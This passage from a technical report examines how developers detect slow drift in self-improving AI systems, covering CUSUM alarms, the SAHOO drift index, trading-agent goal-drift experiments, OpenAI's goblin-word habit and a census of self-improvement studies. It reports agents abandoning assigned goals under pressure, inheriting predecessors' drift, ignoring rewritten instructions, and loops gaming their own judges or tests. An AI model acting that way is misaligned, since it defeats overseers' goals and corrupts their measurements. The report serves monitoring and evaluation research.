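A lower threshold detects a decline sooner but causes more false alarms. The averages below come from tables by SAS, a statistical software company, and assume a slack of 0.5. The point values in brackets apply to the 400-question test.

| Threshold (h) | Rounds to a false alarm, no decline | Rounds to detect a lasting drop of 0.25 standard errors (0.5 points) | Drop of 0.5 (1 point) | Drop of 1 (2 points) |
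|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 118 | 39 | 17 | 6 |
| 4 | 335 | 77 | 27 | 8 |
| 5 | 931 | 142 | 38 | 10 |
| 6 | 2,553 | 251 | 51 | 12 |

In a loop of 200 rounds, a threshold of 3 would produce one or two false alarms on average. A threshold of 5 would usually produce none, but the chart would take 142 rounds to detect a lasting drop of half a point. Reducing the slack to 0.25 and raising the threshold to 8 shortens that delay to 84 rounds, with a false alarm every 737 rounds on average. Late in a run, REUSE's threshold for promoting a change is also several points, so neither method reliably detects very small effects quickly.

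A CUSUM is slightly slower than an ordinary chart at detecting a large, sudden drop. According to the textbook chapter, a CUSUM takes 2.6 rounds on average to detect a drop of three standard errors, compared with 2.0 for an ordinary chart, and people often run both together.

These figures assume that the developer knows the true baseline and that each round's random error is independent of the others. A baseline from one test of 400 questions has a standard error of 2 points. If the first version scored 2 points too high by chance, every later version would look one standard error worse, and the chart would signal after about 10 rounds even if nothing had changed. If the first version scored 2 points too low, a real 2-point decline would look like no change, and the average wait for an alarm would be 931 rounds instead of 10. Testing the first version on 10,000 questions would cut the baseline's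 standard error to 0.4 points.

Errors can also carry over from one round to the next, because successive versions share most of their code. If half of each round's error persists into the next, the sum of many errors has about three times the variance it would have if the errors were independent. Large totals then occur by chance more often, which causes more false alarms.

Using the same questions every round removes some of the noise, because no version gets an easier or harder set. But if the loop also selects candidates on those questions, selection can inflate their scores, and a false gain of 3 points would hide six rounds of half-point losses. The questions used for the chart should therefore not be used for selection.

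Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, warns more generally that results from a model in use depend on one another, because prompts, user feedback and tool outputs all depend on earlier exchanges. The standard statistical assumptions therefore rarely hold. Xie also cites work on groups of agents suggesting that a fixed baseline may be inadequate when agents learn. One response is to keep the original baseline and add a higher one after an audit confirms an improvement.

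*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found these alarms hard to use. In one experiment, the best settings detected only 6.7% of changes when the researchers allowed a 5% false-alarm rate. Performance had been falling since the first turn, so there was no healthy period to use as a baseline. The researchers then removed this decline and added their own drift. A CUSUM rule developed on GPT-4o-mini caught 6 of 18 drifting conversations with Llama 3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. A different rule caught 11 with Llama and 16 with Gemma, but it also raised alarms in 6 and 3, respectively, of the 12 conversations without added drift.

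An alarm tuned for one model may therefore fail on another. It may also fail on later versions of a self-improving system, because they may differ from the version the developer used to set it.

### How SAHOO scores drift

A CUSUM needs a score to track, and *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) proposes one, the Goal Drift Index, that measures how far a model's answers have moved from where they started. In each cycle, the model answers a task, and the system evaluates the answer and prompts the model for a better one. SAHOO combines the index with checks on fixed constraints and an estimate of the risk that quality will fall.

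The index has four components, all of which compare the current output with the starting output.

| Component | Weight | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 0.38 | Overall meaning, using an embedding (a list of numbers that represents a text) |
| Distributional | 0.29 | The spread of recent embeddings |
| Structural | 0.21 | Length, number of lines, code blocks, lists and similar features |
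| Lexical | 0.12 | How often each word or part of a word appears |

The index is the weighted sum:

GDI = 0.38 × semantic + 0.29 × distributional + 0.21 × structural + 0.12 × lexical.

The semantic component is (1 − c)/2, where c is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. It is 0 when they point in the same direction and 0.5 when they are unrelated. The structural component averages the relative change in each feature, capping each change at 1.

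Experts labelled a small number of answers as drifted or not. Sahoo and colleagues then chose the weights and alarm threshold that best matched those labels, setting the threshold at 0.44.

The constraints vary by task. For example, code must be valid Python and avoid forbidden imports, and answers to factual questions must not invent facts or sound overconfident. The constraint score is the share of constraints that an answer meets. If an answer breaks any, the next prompt lists the violations and includes an instruction to fix them.

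The regression risk is the estimated chance that the next answer will be much worse than the best one so far. It depends on the recent trend in quality and its usual variation. For example, if the best score is 0.80, the trend puts the next score at 0.78, and the typical variation is 0.04, the chance of falling more than 0.05 below the best is about 23%.

A run stops when any of these happens:

- quality changes by less than 0.01 for three cycles in a row;
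- the regression risk passes its threshold;
- the constraint score falls to zero;
- the drift index passes its threshold;
- the run reaches the maximum number of cycles.

The third rule is weaker than it sounds, because a constraint score of zero means the answer has broken every constraint. Under this rule, an answer that broke only one of several would not stop the run.

### A measure of difference

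The formulas compare each answer with the model's first answer to the same task. Keeping this reference fixed is a sound way to detect slow drift, because many small changes in the same direction add up.

However, the index has no term for whether either answer is correct, and SAHOO measures quality separately. A large improvement can therefore raise the index more than a harmful change does, as in this invented example. In the first case, a wrong one-line answer to a maths problem becomes a correct solution in numbered steps. In the second, a shop's assistant changes "Refunds are not available after 30 days" to "Refunds are available after 30 days". The semantic and distributional values are rough guesses.

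| Component | Correct solution replaces wrong answer | Assistant drops "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Distributional | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Structural | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| Lexical | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| **Goal Drift Index** | **0.40** | **0.05** |

The correction raises the index almost to the alarm threshold, while the reversed refund policy barely raises it. Someone has to read the answers, or test them against a known standard, to tell which change was an improvement. The index can still help a reviewer decide what to read first, and a rise with no gain in quality is a good reason to look more closely.

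The index also uses the first answer as its baseline, even when that answer is faulty. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model was misaligned, SAHOO measures drift from that misaligned behaviour.

Sahoo and colleagues' experiment probably did not involve self-improvement as Gao and colleagues define it, which requires a change to outlast the task that prompted it. Sahoo and colleagues write of an improved model after each cycle, but the change they describe is a new prompt for the same task. They used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and describe no update to its weights. The experiment appears to test repeated revision of answers, so it provides little evidence about drift from one version of a system to the next.

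### The results on 189 tasks

Sahoo and colleagues ran 63 tasks of each type for up to 20 cycles.

| Task type | Quality, first to last | Average drift index | Broken constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code (HumanEval) | 0.672 → 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Maths (GSM8K) | 0.689 → 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 0.678 → 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

Relative to the starting scores, quality rose by 18.3% on code and 16.8% on maths, but only 3.8% on truthfulness. Of the broken constraints, 91 involved invented facts and 48 involved overconfidence. The pattern is plausible, since a program can check whether code is valid but not whether a confident statement is justified.

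The gains don't independently measure improvement, because the formulas calculate quality from the reference solution and feedback from that calculation goes into the next prompt. A model told that its maths answer was wrong can try another. Testing the final system on new tasks, without that feedback, would show whether it had made any lasting improvement.

Sahoo and colleagues write that unmonitored self-improvement would probably drift much more, but they report no run without the safeguards to test this. The system also used its drift analysis when writing the next prompt, which may have encouraged the model to stay close to its first answer.

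All three averages are below the 0.44 threshold, but averages can hide drift in individual tasks. The overall mean was 0.335, with a standard deviation of 0.120. If the tasks followed a bell curve, about 19%, or 36 tasks, would be above the threshold. The index also rose over time on 68 of the 189 tasks, which is the kind of gradual change it is supposed to reveal.

Several figures in the paper conflict with one another or with its formulas.

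| Quantity | What the paper reports | The problem |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration tasks | 6 in one place, 18 in others | Both cannot be right |
| Tasks that converged | 27.5%, 91.0% and 91.5% | The count given, 173 of 189, is 91.5% |
| Total cycles | 3,780 | This is 20 for every task, but most tasks supposedly converged after about 8 |
| Drops in quality on one task | 117 | A task had at most 20 cycles |
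| Quality gain per unit of drift, truthfulness | 0.599 | The average gain divided by the average index is about 0.07 |

The conflicting counts of calibration tasks matter because the weights and alarm threshold depend on those tasks. Six tasks over three cycles would give 18 labelled answers, and 18 tasks would give 54. Either is a small sample for setting four weights and a threshold, especially when answers to the same task resemble one another.

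The conflicting convergence figures leave it unclear whether the stopping rules worked. If 173 tasks had stopped after an average of 8.2 cycles and the other 16 had run to the 20-cycle limit, the total would be about 1,740 cycles, less than half the number reported. The paper also reports that those 16 tasks passed an alarm threshold after an average of 4.5 cycles, which should have stopped them well before the limit.

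The paper describes its quality score for maths as exact match, which normally gives each problem a 0 or a 1. With an average of 0.689, such scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.46, but the paper reports 0.165. The scores may be averages over several attempts, or may measure something other than exact match. Until someone repeats the experiment, SAHOO is more useful as a design for monitoring than as evidence that the monitoring works.

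### Agents that lose sight of a goal

An experiment can measure goal drift more directly if different goals require opposite actions. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated stock market in which an agent manages a fund. Its instructions tell it either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions. No stock serves both goals, so the researchers can tell from the agent's purchases which one it is following.

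The drift score compares two runs of the same agent, one without competing pressure and one with it. If the agent puts 80% of its budget into the right stocks in the first run and 60% in the second, the score is 0.2. A separate score measures inaction, meaning the agent's failure to sell stocks that no longer suit its goal.

In one test, the agent's goal was either profit or low emissions. Over 30 simulated quarters, news stories and emails pushed it towards the other goal, though none told it outright to change. When the instructions stated the goal plainly, the four models scored 0.51 to 0.93 if the goal was profit and 0.25 to 0.37 if it was low emissions. More forceful instructions significantly reduced drift in every case.

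In another test, agents had to pursue one goal temporarily and then switch to their main goal. The longer the temporary phase lasted, the more they drifted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, never buying the wrong stocks in 240 runs. But after 64 steps of pursuing the temporary goal under pressure, it often kept old stocks it should have sold, with an inaction score of 0.72.

To find the cause, Arike and colleagues changed the agent's history. Replacing it with filler text of the same length produced little drift in most cases, so length alone was probably not the main cause. When they filled it with meaningless replies, drift increased with the number of replies. When they erased the history but kept the agent's investments unchanged, longer temporary phases no longer increased drift. They suggest that agents copy the pattern of their own past behaviour, though most of the correlations behind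 this explanation were not statistically significant.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Under pressure, these models showed almost no drift over 30 steps, but the older GPT-4o-mini still drifted.

The researchers then had each newer model take over after GPT-4o-mini had drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. Versions that reason before answering resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In a harder test with a long temporary phase, only GPT-5.1 recovered fully within ten steps. Most of the others put new money into the right stocks but kept the old ones.

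Any self-improving system that passes its memory or work history to its successor risks this kind of inheritance. A better model may continue its predecessor's mistake even if it passes every test when it starts with an empty history, so developers should also test new versions with the records they will inherit.

Correcting the instructions may not be enough either. Menon and colleagues had agents pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the goal in their instructions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, while the reasoning version of Claude usually switched to the new one.

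These experiments used 10 random seeds for each trading test, and all the newer models took over from the same drifted run. In a second setting, where agents ranked hospital patients, most of the newer models recovered well after taking over. How much drift a model inherits therefore depends heavily on the task. Neither study changed a model's weights or code, so both show drift within a long task rather than across generations of a system.

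### A habit that grew across versions

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes drift across successive models. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Any single mention was harmless, and no test score fell.

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was too familiar in conversation, so OpenAI looked for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word in the search. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch. The total still did not seem alarming, and OpenAI found the cause only after a larger increase with GPT-5.4.

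An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. It mentioned them about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT did. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, a reward meant to encourage playful language had given higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins.

The habit then spread beyond that personality. OpenAI explains that the reward made such words more common in the model's training answers, and that some of those answers became training data for later models, which could then learn the habit. A self-improving system that trains on its own successful answers could reinforce a habit in the same way.

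SAHOO's index would probably miss this kind of drift. Adding one new word to a 300-word answer raises the lexical component by about 0.002 and the whole index by about 0.0002. Someone can see the change only by counting how often the word appears across very many answers and comparing that rate with an early version's.

A CUSUM could track such a count, but the developer would have to know which word to watch. If the developer instead ran separate charts for 10,000 words, each with a false alarm every 931 rounds on average, about 11 charts would give a false alarm each round. OpenAI found the habit because a person had noticed something odd and knew what to count.

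The delay also affected GPT-5.5, which was already in training when OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress these mentions.

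## How often published studies use independent checks

To find slow drift, a developer must measure early and late versions against something outside the loop. In an October 2026 census, Chen and colleagues counted how often researchers report doing this. The census covers 114 studies, in 90 of which the researchers call their own system recursively self-improving. Of those 90 studies, 60% include a test on tasks that weren't used to select the system, but only 11% give development and audit scores for the same rounds.

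### How the census chose its studies

On October 17, 2026, Chen and colleagues searched arXiv, a site where researchers post papers, often before peer review. They looked for titles and abstracts containing "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant, and found 173 records.

A study was eligible if an AI system's outputs, evaluations or experience helped to propose changes, and the loop kept some of them. The researchers also had to run the loop and make a claim about improvement. Loops that failed still counted. Chen and colleagues excluded 49 records, mostly theory papers, benchmarks and surveys, after reading the titles and abstracts, and another 10 after reading the full texts.

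That left 114 studies. In 24 of them, recursive self-improvement is only a motivation, for example when the researchers call their work a step towards it. The other 90 form the main group, because the census compares what researchers claim about their own loops with the evidence they give. Many of the 90 may not meet Pu and colleagues' stricter definition, which requires a system to revise the mechanism that makes improvements. Only 26 claim that this mechanism got better.

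For each study, Chen and colleagues recorded 30 items, such as what the loop changes, which score guides it and who or what grades the final test. They counted a check as absent if the paper did not mention it.

### What the 90 studies report

| Check | What it requires | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Test on unused tasks | Nobody used the tasks to choose changes, settings or saved versions | 54 (60%) |
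| Audits across rounds | An audit of several versions, not just the last | 39 (43%) |
| Paired scores | Development and audit scores for the same rounds | 10 (11%) |
| Audited reruns | At least two runs of the whole loop, with an audit of each result | 20 (22%) |
| Equal-budget comparison | A rival method without the loop gets the same resources | 33 (37%) |
| No-improvement control | The loop runs with useless feedback or useless changes | 17 (19%) |
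| Allowance for noise | The promotion rule takes random error into account | 17 (19%) |

Another 27 studies kept their test tasks only partly separate from the loop, or did not make clear whether they were separate. In 14 of these, the researchers also used the test tasks for selection. Five held out only some of the tasks behind their main result, and eight did not explain how the tasks related to the loop. The remaining nine of the 90 studies had no test beyond the development tasks. Adding the 27 partial or unclear cases to the 54 strict ones would raise the rate from 60% to 90%.

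Audited reruns show whether a loop works reliably or succeeded once by chance. Researchers on MedForge-RSI, a system for detecting faked medical images, often could not reproduce their best single result with other random seeds. Yet 66 of the 90 studies report only one run or do not report the number of runs. Cost is a likely reason, since a single SWE-bench run of the Darwin Gödel Machine cost around $22,000.

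In 25 studies, at least some of the results depended on human or model judgement. Of these, one used only human raters for its audit, four used only model judges, 15 used a mixture of graders, and five had no audit. Some of the mixtures included people, for example in a user study, so the count of one understates human involvement. Still, researchers rarely relied on people alone as the independent check, even for work that no program can grade.

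Of the 14 studies in which the system changed its own evaluator, eight report no fixed outside reference for the changes.

Evidence that the improvement mechanism itself got better is even rarer. Suppose an early mechanism raises one system's score by 1 point and a later mechanism raises a different system's score by 8. The later mechanism may be better, or its system may have been easier to improve. A fair comparison applies both mechanisms to identical copies of one system, with the same budget. Of the 26 studies that claim a better mechanism, 23 make some related comparison, but only four make this one. In one of the four, MetaRSI, the updated mechanism added 7.2 points and the original 4.9.

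### How far to trust the counts

In the first round of coding, a language model read each paper and proposed an answer for every item. To check its work, a person coded a random sample of 30 eligible studies without seeing the model's answers. The two sets of answers differed in 177 of 900 places. A third reader settled each disagreement from the full text, without knowing which answer was the model's, and chose the person's answer in 174 cases.

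Chen and colleagues later excluded one of the 30 studies because its researchers had never run the loop. The table compares the remaining 29 with the other 85.

| Item | Model-assisted codes, 29 studies | Human-checked codes, same 29 | Other 85 studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on unused tasks | 66% | 41% | 64% |
| Audits across rounds | 24% | 45% | 39% |
| Audited reruns | 17% | 14% | 25% |
| No-improvement control | 7% | 28% | 15% |
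| Claims go beyond what the study tested | 17% | 55% | 19% |

The model-assisted coding overcounted tests on unused tasks and missed some other checks. Among the 22 human-checked studies in the main group, 45% had a test on unused tasks, compared with about 65% of the other 68, so the overall figure of 60% is probably too high, although the sample is small. For all 29 studies, the 95% interval around 41% is 26% to 59%.

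Chen and colleagues clarified their rules after the human check and recoded the affected items in every study. But the rate for the other 85 studies is still close to the model's original 66% on the sample, which suggests that some codes may still be too generous. No person checked most of those codes individually. One looks doubtful, because the census lists no audited reruns for the Red Queen Gödel Machine, yet that system's reward-design experiment ran five searches under each condition and tested the results on an unused task. Chen and colleagues may have counted only the main experiments.

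The search also missed relevant work that does not use the phrase, such as the SEAL experiments and the study of reinforcement learning from meta-evaluation. Most of the records are recent, with 153 of the 173 posted in 2026 and 106 since the start of September. Chen and colleagues also coded 20 established works that another survey had selected, 18 of them outside the search. Of the 20, 45% had a test on unused tasks and 25% had audited reruns, so the pattern extends beyond the newest preprints.

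The counts show whether a study ran a check but not how good the check was. Two reruns count the same as twenty, and a test on unused tasks counts even if its grader shares the judge's bias. The counts also provide little information about safety. In the literature that Pu and colleagues reviewed, tests of revised improvement mechanisms focused more on gains in ability than on whether the system still obeyed its constraints or whether people could still intervene.

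### Why slow drift calls for paired scores

The most important figure in the census for slow drift is the 11% of studies with paired scores. This invented example shows what paired scores reveal.

| Round | Development score | Audit score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 5 | 66 | 65 |
| 10 | 72 | 68 |
| 15 | 78 | 67 |
| 20 | 84 | 64 |

A developer with only the development scores would see a steady gain of 24 points. An audit of only the first and last versions would correctly show a gain of 4 points but miss the decline since round 10. That decline averages 0.4 points per round, far too little to notice from one round to the next.

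Auditing every fifth version would reveal the decline but not its cause, which the development scores can help identify. Here they keep rising while the audit scores fall, so the loop is rewarding changes that do not help, as it did when Rentschler and Roberts's model learned to satisfy its own judge. This problem needs a better signal. If both scores fell together, the development signal would still be working and the training would probably be at fault, as in Lin's experiments. The solution would then be to stop earlier or use a different training method.

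Even among the 45 studies in the main group that claim gains build up over many rounds, only seven paired the two scores, although 27 audited several versions.

### Gains that did not carry over

In 64 of the 90 studies, the researchers do not give a pair of development and audit scores that could reveal a gap for even one version. In 22 of the other 26, they report development gains that carried over to the audit only partly or not at all. Researchers may be more likely to publish both scores when they have found a gap, so 22 of 26 is not a failure rate. Some of the gaps were also found in a rival method or a discarded variant, not in the system the researchers recommend.

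The examples still show several ways that a system's internal scores can diverge from outside measures. A-Evolve-Training used a public leaderboard inside its loop and reached record development scores without improving on its outside target. DataFoundry, which improves the way it prepares data, did best after two rounds, and its finance score fell from 66.1 to 58.3 after a third. MASS used one model as the agent, the evaluator and the optimiser. Scores from model judges rose, while scores on two benchmarks with executable tests fell from 37.5 to 35.2 and from 62.6 to 61.1.

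An average gain can also hide losses on individual benchmarks. In *ECG-RSI*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to interpret electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. Over three rounds, its average accuracy on questions rose from 34.57% to 56.04%. According to the census, the error rate on the examples that guided the loop fell from 39.63% to 21.33%. But the average gain on seven outside benchmarks shrank from 13.07 points in the first round to 3.01 in the second and 0.38 in the third, when scores on three of the seven fell. The shrinking gains may reflect ordinary diminishing returns.

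Results on unused tasks from the same benchmark can also be too favourable. *RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared methods that rewrite the harness around a fixed model, Claude Opus 4.8. Each method worked on 120 legal tasks. The researchers then tested the rewritten harnesses on 40 unused legal tasks and on three other benchmarks of workplace tasks.

| Method | Development tasks | Unused legal tasks | Average of three other benchmarks |
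|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 93.0 | 89.2 | 40.6 |
| HarnessX | 91.8 | 89.1 | 39.7 |
| TTHE | 91.1 | 88.5 | 38.0 |
| AHE | 90.7 | 88.7 | 39.2 |
| RRSI without its restrictions | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 |

Every method beat the starting harness by 1.6 to 2.3 points on the unused legal tasks. A study with only this test would meet the census's strict definition. Yet only RRSI gained more than a point on the other benchmarks. The other methods' weaker results there may not matter to a developer who needs a harness only for legal work, but they undermine a claim of general improvement. Chen and colleagues found no audited reruns in this study, so luck may explain part of RRSI's lead.

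RRSI allows fewer edits at a time as the run goes on, and a critic model rejects edits written for particular tasks. Each candidate must also score no more than a fixed margin below the best score so far. If the best score is 90 and the margin is 1, every later candidate needs at least 89. Unlike SEAL's pass mark, which can fall with each weaker incumbent, this minimum never falls, so small losses cannot add up, although the rule only protects against losses that the development tasks measure.

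In the robotics loop that learned to stop on the boundary of its reach test, improving one step did little for the whole task. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026) describes a robot that had to put condiments on the top shelf of a fridge, a task of about 15 steps. If each of the other 14 steps works 80% of the time, raising one step from 60% to 80% adds only 0.9 percentage points to the success rate of the whole task (0.2 × 0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.009). In round 118, an improved grasp beat the old version on unseen scenes, but the robot completed no tasks in the next five rounds because it usually failed before the grasp mattered.

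The tests had faults. When Wang repeated the trials in which old and new versions had given different results, nearly half of the differences disappeared. The loop also accepted about two dozen changes that had only fixed failures the agent had already seen. The old version already did so well on new scenes that the rules required no improvement there. People made 113 repairs to the tests, memory and instructions around the agent, about two for every change the loop accepted. The agent helped diagnose several of the faults when it declined to make a change and explained why.
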